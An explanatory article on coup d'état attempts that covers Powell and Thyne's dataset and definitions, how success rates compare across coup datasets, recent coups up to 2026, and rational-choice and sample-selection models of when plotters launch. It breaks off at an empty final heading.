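# Why coup attempts succeed, and what plotters learn from coups in other countries

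## What counts as a coup attempt, and why most plotters get one try

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the head of government. The plotters use their posts in the army, police or ministries against the ruler they serve. Most coups kill few people. They were a common way to change governments in the second half of the twentieth century, especially in Africa and the Americas, and they still happen.

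The most widely used list of coup attempts comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. They counted 457 attempts in 94 states. In 227 of these, just under half, the plotters took power and held it for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne still update the list, which now has a tentative entry for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

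About half of coup attempts succeed, which is surprising given how little practice the plotters can have had. An officer who joins a coup has usually never seen another from the inside. Powell and Thyne did not record whether plotters had tried before, so their list gives no separate success rate for beginners. Still, beginners must account for many of the attempts, and they seem to win about as often as they lose. Plotters choose when to move, and a plot that its own members think hopeless never reaches the list, so the success rate doesn't show that coups are easy or that officers are naturally good at them.

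### The definition and its neighbours

Powell and Thyne compared 14 earlier datasets, whose authors disagreed about what they were counting, and settled on a definition with three tests.

The target must be the chief executive. The list therefore excludes the Argentine military's action in 1959, which forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign but left him in office.

The perpetrators must belong to the state. Some earlier scholars counted only coups by the armed forces, while others counted those by any organised faction. Powell and Thyne include soldiers, security officers and civilian members of the government, because civilians in government often start a coup alone and the army decides later whether to back them. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia tried this and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. A list of purely military coups would leave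 out failures like his and so make coups look more successful than they are.

The tactics must be illegal, though they need not be violent. In 2008 General Anupong of Thailand bluntly advised the prime minister to resign during mass protests, which was lawful and therefore not a coup. Turkey's "postmodern" coup of 1997, in which the generals pressed an elected government out of office, is less clear. In an interview that Transcend reposted, Powell explained that he and Thyne leave it out because they could not be definite about it.

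An attempt must also be overt, meaning that somebody visibly moves to take power. Powell and Thyne exclude rumours and plots that go no further. Many plots are too obscure for the press to notice, and governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for arrests.

With these tests in hand a reader can tell a coup from the events that resemble it:

- A revolution comes from the population. South Korean students protested and rioted against President Rhee in 1960, and he eventually resigned, but nobody inside the government had tried to seize power.
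- A civil war sets an armed organisation outside the state against it. When the FMLN, the Salvadoran guerrilla movement, launched its first big offensive in 1981, its leaders called on soldiers to defect. Powell and Thyne found no part of the government that helped them.
- A mutiny is disobedience without a bid for power. Police in Nepal revolted against their officers over poor food and never challenged the prime minister.
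- An assassination counts as a coup attempt only if the killers act for a conspiracy inside the state that means to take over. The killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 meets that condition. Powell and Thyne hold that the killing of President Habyarimana of Rwanda in 1994 does not, though investigators have long disagreed over whether rebels or men from his own army shot down his plane, and the coding turns on the answer.
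- In a self-coup the ruler is the one who breaks the law, to gain power beyond what the office allows. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted one when he declared martial law in December 2024.

A coup can have foreign help as long as the foreigners play a supporting part. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, with help from the CIA. Idi Amin's removal from power in Uganda in 1979 does not count, because Tanzania's army drove him out.

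How a coup attempt is defined changes the count considerably. Powell and Thyne rejected about 810 of the 1,259 entries in older datasets that needed checking. Some 153 were rebel fighting, 167 had never gone beyond a plot or a rumour, and 52 were self-coups. The codebook that Powell and Thyne (2011) published with the data lists the reason for most rejections, so other scholars can restore a whole class of cases and see how the results change.

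In July 2013, after huge demonstrations, Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi, and the public argued over whether this was a coup or a revolution. Koehler and a co-author classify such cases as "endgame coups", in which the military leadership steps in at the end of a popular uprising. By Powell and Thyne's tests, Morsi's removal was clearly a coup because state insiders illegally removed the chief executive, even though the protests may explain why they acted.

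*When Coups Win*, by the economist Francesco Capozza (2026), gives a theoretical reason for distinguishing crowds from coups. In its model, weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and sheer numbers add nothing. On that view, a mob of any size is different in kind from a coup.

### Why a second try is rare

Plotters can practise parts of a coup, since soldiers drill and officers know their own units, but they cannot test how everyone else will react. Dia could find out what the Senegalese army would do only after he had acted, when it was too late to use the information.

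The nearest substitute for a trial attempt is to ask people beforehand whether they would join, which is dangerous. Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election of October 2022 and, while still in office, called in the commanders of the armed forces and showed them a draft decree for overturning the result. According to the police report summarised in *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil's 2022 election* (De Bruin and Sullivan, 2025), the navy commander and the defence minister were in favour, but the army and air force commanders refused, and their refusal stopped the plan. Bolsonaro wanted a self-coup, but anyone who must recruit commanders has the same problem. Asking them gave him a reliable forecast, but it also created witnesses, and the meeting became part of the case against him. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison.

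Secrecy also cuts plotters off from advice. Ordinary planners can consult critics and people with experience. Each person a plotter consults is one more who may reveal the plot, and the few people with experience of coups are mostly in government, in prison or abroad. Plotters can therefore check their judgement only with each other, and they have all already agreed to take part.

Plotters who fail also risk severe punishment. De Bruin and Sullivan cite an estimate that slightly over 60 percent of the conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010 were imprisoned or executed. Political scientists who have compiled a dataset of every attempt since the Second World War wrote in Talking Points Memo in September 2025 that about 40 percent got off fairly lightly, often with demotion, dismissal or exile, and that most leaders of failed coups survive. Christian Malanga, an exiled former army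 captain, did not. He died in the shootout that ended his attempt to take power in the Democratic Republic of Congo in May 2024. Even in South Korea, a democracy where the attempt had collapsed quickly, the courts gave Yoon a life sentence, which many South Koreans thought too lenient, according to The Guardian Weekly's *Coup-out?*.

An officer who escapes prison usually loses what he would need to try again. De Bruin and Sullivan point out that a purge takes away an officer's weapons and his command of troops, whereas a civilian politician who fails may keep his popular following. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, argue that a failed coup also gives a dictator information about which members of the ruling group are disloyal and an opportunity to remove them.

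Success also shortens a coup-maker's career. The winner now holds the office that others may attack, and his experience helps him mainly to defend it.

Plotters tend to get one try, but some get more. The share of plotters who are punished is not the share who never try again, and the 40 percent who are punished lightly may get another chance. Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup in Ghana in May 1979, then seized power that June and again in 1981. Hugo Chávez was jailed for a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency by election in 1998. A coup attempt is still close to a one-shot decision, because a plotter who expects to be dead, imprisoned or without troops if he fails has to plan as though he will get no second chance.

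### First for whom, and skilled at what

A coup attempt can be a "first" for a person who has never joined one, for a group that has never acted together, or for a country where no one has tried before.

A coup attempt is often a first for the country, the group or the individual plotter, but not for all three. Rawlings made his first attempt in Ghana in 1979, but the army had already overthrown governments there in 1966 and 1972. In Libya, a circle of young officers around Muammar Gaddafi overthrew the monarchy in 1969 and governed through a twelve-member Revolutionary Command Council. In 1975 a faction of that council, with several army officers, organised a coup against Gaddafi and failed. This was the faction's first attempt as a group, but its council members had come to power through the 1969 coup. Their experience did not bring them success, but one case can hardly show that experience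 is useless, particularly when Gaddafi had the same experience.

Plotters in the same country may also hold very different positions relative to the ruler. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, separates coup-makers who belong to the ruler's coalition from those outside it. Sierra Leone had both kinds during one civil war. Junior officers outside the government took power in 1992, and their leader's own deputy ousted him in 1996. Unlike the 1992 officers, the deputy could see from the inside how the government worked.

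Powell and Thyne count 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010. At most 94 of those attempts, about a fifth, can have been the first in their country, and the rest took place where somebody had tried before. So even a plotter who has never attempted a coup may have colleagues who remember the last one, know how it went wrong, and have thought about which side they would take next time.

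The risk figures in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* are consistent with this. Countries that had a coup in the past five years have a predicted risk about ten percentage points higher. The paper suggests that an earlier coup shows that a coup is possible and makes it easier for later plotters to coordinate. But the finding is about countries, and the weak courts and restless army that produced the first coup may also have produced the next, without any individual having learned anything.

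"Skill" needs the same care, because a plotter can be good at one part of the business and bad at another.

**Choosing the moment** is the ability to judge when an attempt has a fair chance, and to wait or give up when it does not. Capozza's account of the success rate depends on this ability. "Coups are launched, not drawn," he writes. Plotters move at the first moment when their prospects justify the risk, so their success rate reflects how much risk they will accept. If that is right, a rate near one half may only mean that beginners avoid attempts with poor odds, and it is not evidence that they are good at seizing buildings or commanding troops. The argument assumes that plotters estimate their chances reasonably well, but beginners might not.

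**Carrying it out** covers the hours or days after the attempt begins, when officers, ministers and units decide whom to obey. Dia failed at this stage, as did the leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991, who removed President Gorbachev for only three days.

**Holding power afterwards** can last for years, but the seven-day rule covers only the first week. A junta that falls in its second month therefore counts as a success, as does a ruler like Gaddafi, who lasted from 1969 to 2011. Not all coup-makers want to stay in power. The officers who overthrew Mauritania's government in 2005 went on to hold elections and barred members of the military from standing. Powell and Thyne considered a stricter test, under which a coup succeeds only if it installs a government the plotters chose, but rejected it because nobody can reliably establish what plotters wanted.

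### Contagion and technique transfer

Plotters with little experience of their own might learn from coups in other countries. Foreign coups could affect them in two ways. Coup contagion means that a coup in one country raises the chance of a coup in another, so it affects whether and when people try. Technique transfer means that plotters carry out their coup differently because of something they learned from another one.

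Contagion and transfer can each occur without the other. Officers who already have a plan may see a neighbouring junta go unpunished and bring the date forward without changing the plan, which is contagion without transfer. Transfer can occur without contagion when there is no wave of coups, since plotters may change their plan after studying a coup that took place thirty years earlier on a different continent.

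People often talk of coups spreading, but they usually mean only that the coups happened close together. International IDEA, in *The 2021 coup pandemic*, placed Myanmar's coup of February 2021 under the heading "A pandemic of coups". The Myanmar generals' stated grievance was domestic, unproven fraud in the November 2020 election. Several coups in one year may have influenced each other, or they may share an outside cause, such as an economic crisis that hit all the countries. We can't tell which from the dates, let alone whether officers in one country copied the methods of those in another. That requires evidence of what the plotters read, whom they met, and what they then did differently.

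The success rate may not show whether plotters have learned from coups abroad. Better technique should make an attempt more likely to succeed, but if Capozza is right about when plotters move, it also makes more plots look worth launching. Groups that would once have stayed quiet now take the risk, so the number of attempts rises while the share that succeed barely changes. The count would then look much the same whether plotters had learned a great deal from abroad or had only been encouraged.

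## Coup datasets and the finding that about half of attempts succeed

The figure of one half comes from lists that political scientists compiled from press reports and older lists. Scholars agree fairly well on how many coups have succeeded, because a new ruler is hard to miss, but much less on how many have failed. A failed coup may be over before any foreign reporter hears of it, and the surviving government controls much of what the public learns.

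### How Powell and Thyne built their list

Powell and Thyne merged the 14 earlier datasets and got 2,141 possible coups between 1950 and 2006. Many entries lacked a day or month, so they matched 882 entries to fuller ones in another dataset. That left 1,259 events to look up, mostly in the archives of the New York Times, in Keesing's (a digest of world news) and in the press database Lexis-Nexis. Confirming 377 of these was easy because at least two datasets agreed on the exact date and outcome. The researchers could confirm only 73 of the rest.

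That made 450 attempts. Powell and Thyne then searched press reports for the whole period up to 2010 and found seven coup attempts that no earlier scholar had listed (they report seven but name ten). This raised the total to 457, of which 49.7 percent succeeded.

Nearly half of the 809 events that Powell and Thyne rejected were rebel offensives, plots or self-coups. The largest group, 171 events, was alleged coups for which they found no evidence. In a few of these cases an earlier scholar had apparently typed the wrong country or year. Others may be real events that the scholar knew about from a local source. Another 89 or so were too vague to identify (the text prints 139, but only 89 fits the paper's percentages and total). Arthur Banks, for instance, recorded one successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961 without a day or month, while other compilers gave three different dates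 in that year. Powell and Thyne also dropped 46 events that did not threaten the chief executive. For example, in December 1964 South Vietnam's military leaders dissolved the legislature and arrested politicians but left President Phan Khac Suu in office.

The 171 unverifiable events are the best available clue to what Powell and Thyne's list misses. The New York Times supplied 77 percent of the sources they cite, so they might have missed coups in places with few Western reporters. Unverifiable events are somewhat more common in the regions that Western media cover least, but the differences are small enough to be chance, and there is no clear trend over time. This is only partly reassuring, because the test covers only events that earlier scholars had recorded.

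The older lists also favoured successes. According to Powell and Thyne's codebook, three of the 14 datasets (Banks, Janowitz and O'Kane) contain no failed attempts, so a successful coup had more chances of reaching the candidate list than a failed one.

If Powell and Thyne had missed 110 failed attempts, the true success rate would be 40 percent, and if they had missed 224, it would be a third. A data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) suggests that they missed far fewer. It covers the failed attempts on their list in about 126 pages and adds failures they left out in about four, which would be fewer than ten cases if the entries are of similar length. But a second search through similar newspapers would probably miss the same events as the first.

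The success rate has hardly changed as the list has grown. The list held 475 attempts and 235 successes by 2017, and 491 attempts and 245 successes (49.9 percent) by 2023. Powell and Thyne warn on their data page that updates due in the autumn of 2026 will bring substantial revisions.

### What the coding rules do to the rate

Powell and Thyne concede that their seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, use ten days to allow time for both domestic and foreign reactions to affect the outcome. Their Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset records 229 successes in 477 attempts up to 2017, six fewer successes than Powell and Thyne count for the same years. Even if the three extra days explained the whole difference, they would lower the success rate by only about one and a half percentage points.

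Albrecht and his co-authors removed 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others, so the two lists differ more than their totals suggest. They dropped attempts led by civilians, attempts whose plotters they could not identify, and a few that they judged to be mutinies. The success rates in the two lists are still within two percentage points of each other, so the finding that about half of attempts succeed does not seem to depend on borderline cases.

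Leaving out plots affects the success rate much more. If Powell and Thyne had counted as failures the 167 events in which nobody visibly moved to take power, it would have fallen from 50 to 36 percent. For example, they left out an alleged plot in Haiti in October 2000, when the government arrested eight senior police officers and no outsider could tell whether they would have acted. They also exclude coups that a government first alleges later, in court.

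Monty and Donna Marshall's *Coup Data Codebook 2015*, from the Center for Systemic Peace, has separate codes for successful coups, failed attempts, plots, and plots that only the government alleges, so users can decide which to count.

Albrecht and his co-authors compared their list with five others, including those of the political scientists Naunihal Singh and Erica De Bruin. The failures and rates below are calculated from their counts.

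| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 248 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 240 | 49% |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 320 | 40% |
| Cline Center, military coups only | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 284 | 44% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 233 | 51% |
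| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 202 | 51% |

Four of these lists cover the same years, 1950 to 2017. They include 207 to 235 successes, but the number of failures varies more, from 202 to 320. The Marshalls' success rate is the lowest mainly because they count about 80 more failed attempts than Powell and Thyne do. "About half" is a fair summary, but a careful scholar with slightly different rules can get 40 percent.

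All six lists count attempts, not plotters, so their overall success rates don't show how often first-time plotters succeed. Jerry Rawlings's two attempts in Ghana in 1979, for example, count as one failure and one success. A group that keeps trying until it takes power can therefore have a low success rate.

Newer datasets record more about who the plotters were. Albrecht and his co-authors sort coups by whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite, and do not go by rank alone. They class Egypt's 1952 coup as one by outsiders, although a general took part, because Colonel Nasser led it and was not yet part of the regime. They class Nasser's 1954 move against that general, Naguib, as a coup by insiders, because Nasser by then sat on the ruling council. Insiders succeed much more often. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset,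 which separates coups that aim to replace a whole regime from those that only change its leader. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) covers 1950 to 2020 and finds that soldiers lead most coups and civilians only a few.

### Success per attempt and success per known plot

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is the largest dataset, partly because it includes conspiracies that ended before an attempt. Its February 2026 version lists 1,161 events since 1945: 472 "realized" coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The 472 successes are 54 percent of the 880 attempts, or 41 percent of all 1,161 known plots if every attempt began as a plot.

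The Cline Center's 54 percent success rate is a little higher than Powell and Thyne's, but the two lists cover different events. The Cline Center's list starts five years earlier and includes coups by rebels and by sitting rulers (self-coups), which Powell and Thyne leave out. Self-coups may well succeed more often than other coups, because a ruler who extends his own power already controls the palace and the chain of command.

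The success rate falls from 54 to 41 percent when scholars also count plots that were discovered or collapsed before the plotters moved. By the Cline count, about a quarter of known plots ended this way. The usual figure leaves them out.

The Cline Center's distinction between a plot and an attempt can be a matter of judgement. It first listed the events of December 2022 in Brazil, when Jair Bolsonaro sounded out his commanders, as an attempt, but later reclassified them as a conspiracy. In February 2026 it published a new version of its dataset a week after the previous one to correct a single event it had mistakenly marked as a conspiracy. The event's identification number contains the date of the Guinea-Bissau takeover, 26 November 2025.

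As researchers have searched further, they have mostly found coups that did not succeed, which has lowered the register's success rate. The Cline Center edition covering the years to 2023 had 1,000 events: 443 successes, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. Staff have since added 161 events. Only 48 came from the regular yearly search, while 66 came from events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from Colpus. The number of successes rose by 29, failed attempts by 56 and conspiracies by 76. The success rate fell from 56 to 54 percent of attempts and from 44 to 41 percent of known plots.

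The 41 percent figure is too low if governments made up some of the conspiracies. If one in three were fictional, the success rate per real plot would be 44 percent. The figure is too high if many plots never came to light, which seems more likely, since conspirators who lose their nerve have good reason to keep quiet. If two more plots went unrecorded for each conspiracy on the list, the rate would be 27 percent. Nobody knows how many went unrecorded, so 41 percent is best read as the success rate of plots that became known.

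### Differences between countries and regions

In Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2010, coup attempts succeeded at similar rates across regions. Plotters succeeded in 51.5 percent of 169 attempts in Africa, 48.3 percent of 145 in the Americas, 45.8 percent of 72 in the Middle East, 55.9 percent of 59 in Asia and four of 12 in Europe. These differences are no larger than chance would produce (a chi-squared test on the counts gives about 3.0 with four degrees of freedom).

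Countries differ more. In a tabulation of the Powell and Thyne data up to 2023, these eleven have had the most attempts:

| Country | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 23 | 11 |
| Argentina | 20 | 7 |
| Sudan | 17 | 6 |
| Haiti | 13 | 9 |
| Venezuela | 13 | 0 |
| Iraq | 12 | 4 |
| Syria | 12 | 8 |
| Thailand | 12 | 8 |
| Ecuador | 11 | 5 |
| Burundi | 11 | 5 |
| Guatemala | 10 | 5 |

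Chance can explain most of this spread. If every attempt had an even chance of success, a country with 13 attempts would have nine or more successes about 13 percent of the time, so Haiti's record is unremarkable. Venezuela's 13 straight failures would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 tries, so something about the country, its army or its governments probably made coups harder to win there. The starting date also makes Venezuela's governments look more secure than they were, since soldiers overthrew presidents there in 1945 and 1948, just before the list begins.

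The eleven countries had 68 successes in 154 attempts, or 44 percent, against 53 percent in the rest of the world. The tabulation leaves out Burkina Faso, which has had nine successful coups according to VOA's *By The Numbers* and 11 attempts according to Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*. Including it raises the rate to 47 percent. Officers in these countries had more past coups to learn from than officers anywhere else, but their attempts did not succeed more often, though their governments could study the same history.

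National counts also depend on coding. Powell and Thyne list the April 2023 attack by a paramilitary force on Sudan's regular army as a failed coup, but others would call it the start of a civil war. Pew Research Center (2017), using a different dataset that goes back to the Second World War, counted ten successful coups in Thailand and eight in Bolivia, while the tabulation above has eight and eleven.

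### Whether the rate has risen as coups became rarer

Coup attempts have become much less common. Powell and Thyne's list has about eight a year from 1950 to 2002 and between two and three a year from 2003 to 2023. Scholars and journalists disagree about what happened to the success rate over the same period.

Powell and Thyne reported in 2011 that 12 of the 18 coup attempts since 2003 had succeeded, which they took as a sign that plotters had recently become more successful. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful*, written after Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, relied on that paper. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myanmar coups are becoming more successful and more sophisticated* (2021) quoted a later statement by Thyne and Powell that coups over the last decade or so had had a "far higher success rate" than before. Pew Research Center had reached the opposite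 conclusion in November 2017, finding that only a quarter of the 24 attempts so far that decade had succeeded, compared with well over half between 1946 and 1969.

Subtracting each total in Powell and Thyne's list from the next, using the totals for 2010, 2017 and 2023, gives a rough check. Any revision of older entries between versions would shift the numbers a little.

| Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
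|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2002 | 439 | 215 | 49% |
| 2003–2010 | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| 2011–2017 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 2018–2023 | 16 | 10 | 63% |

The success rate fluctuates because each recent period has fewer than 20 attempts, so two or three different outcomes would change it noticeably. Since 2003, plotters have succeeded in 30 of 52 attempts, or 58 percent, compared with 49 percent in earlier years. A gap of that size would appear by chance more than a fifth of the time. The evidence for a real rise is even weaker because Powell and Thyne chose 2003 as the turning point after seeing the data.

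Pew's success rate is much lower mostly because Pew counts more failed attempts. A quarter of its 24 attempts is six successes, close to the eight in the table, but Pew counts 18 failures where Powell and Thyne count ten. The two sources cover slightly different years, but that cannot explain so large a gap. The sources differ on which small or confused events of the 2010s were coup attempts.

Powell and Thyne found that the success rate also swung in earlier decades, peaking around 1970 and 1980 and then declining until about 2000. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, there were about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, and roughly half succeeded. The number of attempts has since fallen by more than two thirds, but the share that succeed is still about half. Models of the decision to launch a coup offer a reason why the success rate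 should move so independently of the number of attempts.

The most recent attempts fit the same pattern. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar removed President Andry Rajoelina. On 26 November soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau and stopped the announcement of election results. They promised to hand over power within a year but were still in charge when the year ended, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026). On 7 December soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had ousted President Patrice Talon, but their coup failed. The Republican Guard fought them at his residence, and Nigeria sent troops and carried out strikes to support the government, according to Vanguard's *Benin hunts soldiers behind failed coup* (2025).

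The fourth attempt, in Niger on 29 August 2026, is harder to classify. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (ABC News, 2026) describes a mutiny by young soldiers, while *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (Salah Ben Hammou, allAfrica, 2026) describes an apparent attempt to seize power. Powell and Thyne have tentatively listed it as a coup attempt. If they keep it, two of these four attempts succeeded. With about 500 attempts on record, one more success or failure changes the overall success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

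## Models of the decision to launch and of the struggle that follows

Coup attempts have become much rarer since the 1970s, yet about half still succeed. Both can be true in a simple model where plotters attempt a coup only when the odds are good enough. The first step is to work out how good the odds must be.

### The launch threshold

Suppose that success is worth W to the plotters, that failure costs them L, and that doing nothing is worth zero. If their chance of success is p, a coup brings an expected gain of pW and an expected loss of (1 − p)L. They move when the gain is larger:

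pW > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L / (W + L).

The fraction L / (W + L) is the launch threshold, the chance of success above which plotters think a coup is worth attempting. It depends only on the ratio of the two stakes, L and W.

| Stakes | Launch threshold |
|---|---|
| Success is worth twice what failure costs (W = 2L) | 33% |
| The stakes are equal (W = L) | 50% |
| Failure costs twice what success is worth (L = 2W) | 67% |
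| Failure costs four times what success is worth (L = 4W) | 80% |

Qi (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, applied this calculation to Powell and Thyne's list and treated W and L as roughly equal, because nobody can measure the value of ruling a country or the harm of being shot. Equal stakes give a threshold of 50 percent, and Qi noted that the recorded success rate is 49.9 percent. But W and L need not be equal just because nobody can measure them, and plotters with quite different stakes could produce the same success rate.

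Doing nothing is rarely worth exactly zero. If it is worth S, plotters act when p exceeds (L + S) / (W + L). For an officer in danger, S is negative. Qi gives the example of Idi Amin, who overthrew President Obote of Uganda in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from his command. If W and L are both 100 and S is −50, the threshold drops to 25 percent, so such an officer may sensibly launch a coup that will probably fail. A general whose good salary and secure post are worth 30 on the same scale needs a 65 percent chance.

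The value of winning also depends on what the winner can do with the office. In *Electoral Reversals*, a plotter who takes power then chooses between holding elections and staying on without them. Suppose that foreign donors can force the winner into an early election, and that this halves the value of winning. If the gain from winning previously equaled the loss from failing, the minimum chance of success at which a plotter would act rises from 50 to 67 percent. Fewer plots would then go ahead, and those that did would succeed more often.

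### How the success rate relates to the threshold

The threshold is the lowest chance of success that plotters will accept. The success rate is the average chance across the attempts they make. The two are equal when prospects improve gradually and plotters judge them correctly. For example, a plot might begin with a 10 percent chance and gain a point or two each week as more colonels join. If the threshold is 50 percent, the plotters launch in the week they reach it. Every other group with the same stakes and the same slow progress does the same, and half of them succeed.

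The success rate exceeds the threshold when the plotters' chances jump past it. If a ruler falls ill abroad or a loyal commander dies, a plot's chance of success might rise overnight from 30 to 70 percent. Plotters who would have acted at 50 percent then have no opportunity to do so, and attempts that follow such jumps succeed 70 percent of the time.

Overconfidence lowers the success rate of coups below the chance of success that plotters require before launching. Plotters who consistently overrate their chances by 15 percentage points will launch when they think they have a 50 percent chance, but succeed only 35 percent of the time. Such errors must be common, because secrecy stops plotters from consulting anyone who has not already agreed to take part.

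A recorded success rate of one half is therefore hard to interpret. It could come from plotters who stand to lose as much as they might win and judge their chances accurately, or from plotters who stand to lose twice what they might win, and so want a 67 percent chance of success, but overestimate their chances by 17 points.

### Skill at choosing when to move

Plotters can win more often than chance would suggest even if they are not good at carrying out a coup. Suppose that half of all opportunities offer a 70 percent chance of success and the other half offer 30 percent. Plotters judge from the signs which kind they have, are right 80 percent of the time, and act only when the signs are good. They would succeed in 62 percent of their attempts, compared with 50 percent if they ignored the signs.

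Of 100 opportunities, 50 are strong and 50 are weak. The signs look good in 40 of the strong ones and, misleadingly, in 10 of the weak ones, so the plotters launch 50 coups. They can expect to succeed in 28 of the 40 strong cases and 3 of the 10 weak ones, for a total of 31 successes in 50 attempts, or 62 percent.

Suppose plotters have 100 opportunities to launch a coup and act only on the 50 that look most promising. They succeed in 31 of these, or 62 percent. Had they also acted on the other 50, they would have succeeded in 19 of those, or 38 percent, and their overall success rate would have been 50 percent. Their troops are no better trained than anyone else's, so the 12-point gain comes entirely from choosing when to act. This is the selection effect, which distorts observed success rates because only plots judged promising become attempts and get counted.

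Someone with only the list of attempts might well attribute the 62 percent success rate to good organisation. A second set of plotters with no judgement, but enough skill in execution to add 12 percentage points to every attempt's chance of success, would also win 62 percent of the time, but they would launch 100 coups where the first set launched 50. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know how many opportunities there were, and the coup datasets record only attempts and, at best, the plots that came to light.

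Good signs are also weaker evidence than they seem. A plotter who sees them may put his chance of success at 70 percent when it is really 62, because some good signs are mistaken. If he would lose twice as much from failure as he would gain from success, he needs a chance above 67 percent to justify launching. He therefore launches when he shouldn't, and his expected result is a loss of 0.14W, where W is his gain from success (0.62W − 0.38 × 2W = −0.14W). Even a plotter without vanity can make this error, because any uncertain estimate that clears a high bar is more likely to be too high than too low. A first-time plotter also has no earlier estimates of his own to check it against.

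### Better execution and the number of attempts

If plotters do get better at carrying out coups, the success rate may not show it. Take the same 100 opportunities, with equal stakes and a threshold of 50 percent, and suppose better technique raises the chance of success in each by the same number of percentage points.

| Points added by better execution | Chance when the signs are good | Chance when the signs are bad | Attempts | Success rate |
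|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 50 | 62% |
| 6 | 68% | 44% | 50 | 68% |
| 11 | 73% | 49% | 50 | 73% |
| 13 | 75% | 51% | 100 | 63% |

At first the improvement raises the success rate. Once it lifts the chance of success on bad days above 50 percent, plotters also attempt coups on those days, and the success rate falls almost back to where it started. Plotters are now 13 points better at staging a coup and succeed 63 times instead of 31, but their success rate is one point higher than before.

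When prospects improve gradually, the success rate does not change. Suppose that 100 plots would each climb slowly to some best chance of success, that these best chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and that plotters launch when their chance reaches 50 percent. Then 50 plots launch and 25 succeed. If every plot's best chance rises by ten points, 60 launch and 30 succeed, so there are a fifth more attempts but the success rate is still one half.

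The same reasoning applies to governments. Better protection for the ruler lowers every plot's chance of success, so fewer plots reach the threshold for launching, and those that do still succeed about as often. This would explain why attempts have become rare while the success rate has stayed the same. Attempts could also have become rarer because office is worth less or because officers have better alternatives.

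A few changes that help plotters would lower the success rate. If failed plotters could escape into exile more easily, for example, L would be smaller and plotters would accept worse odds. Researchers who measured skill by the success rate would then wrongly conclude that plotters were becoming less skilled.

### Estimating attempts and outcomes together

The selection effect also makes it hard to tell why some coups succeed. Suppose a loyal army halves a typical plot's chances. Plotters who face a loyal army will act only when they have some other advantage that no dataset records, such as the support of a well-placed minister. Recorded attempts in countries with loyal armies will then succeed nearly as often as the rest, and loyalty will appear to matter little in a simple comparison.

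Sample-selection models are used to try to correct for unmeasured advantages that may both lead plotters to attempt a coup and help them succeed. These models consist of two equations estimated together. In the version in *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, the first equation covers every country in every year and gives the probability of an attempt. The second covers only the attempts and gives the probability that each succeeds. Each equation has an error term for everything the researchers could not measure. The model allows the two errors to be correlated, so the second equation can take these advantages into account.

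The correction for selection works best with a variable that affects whether plotters try but not whether they win. Anything that changes the chance of winning also changes the decision to try, so the variable must change only the stakes, and few variables do that. Oil wealth, for instance, makes office more valuable but also pays for a presidential guard. Without such a variable, the correction depends on the assumed shape of the error terms, which researchers cannot check directly.

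Qi uses a selection model because coups are rare yet often succeed. Powell and Thyne count 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about 4 attempts per 100 country-years. Military regimes face about five times as many attempts per year as regimes run by a dominant party. They account for 5.6 percent of country-years and more than 22 percent of attempts, while dominant-party regimes account for 22.6 percent of country-years and 16.7 percent of attempts.

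Coup attempts succeed at similar rates across regime types, which *Prospective Impact* takes as a sign that plotters select their moments. The launch threshold would produce this pattern if the stakes are similar everywhere. But success rates would also be similar if regime type affected only how much officers want a coup, not whether they can win, so the similarity does not settle which explanation is right.

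Studying attempts and outcomes together can still explain findings that seem to conflict. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* applies this approach to coup-proofing, the measures a government takes to make a coup harder. One such measure is counterbalancing, in which the ruler sets armed units outside the regular army against it. This is expected to make a plot harder for soldiers to organise. Another is to give the army more money, which should make soldiers less willing to rebel but better able to win if they do. In terms of the launch threshold, money raises S, the value of doing nothing, so fewer plots go ahead and those that do have better odds. Generous military budgets would therefore appear to protect a ruler in a study of attempts alone, but to endanger him in a study of outcomes alone.

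### Choosing a side within hours

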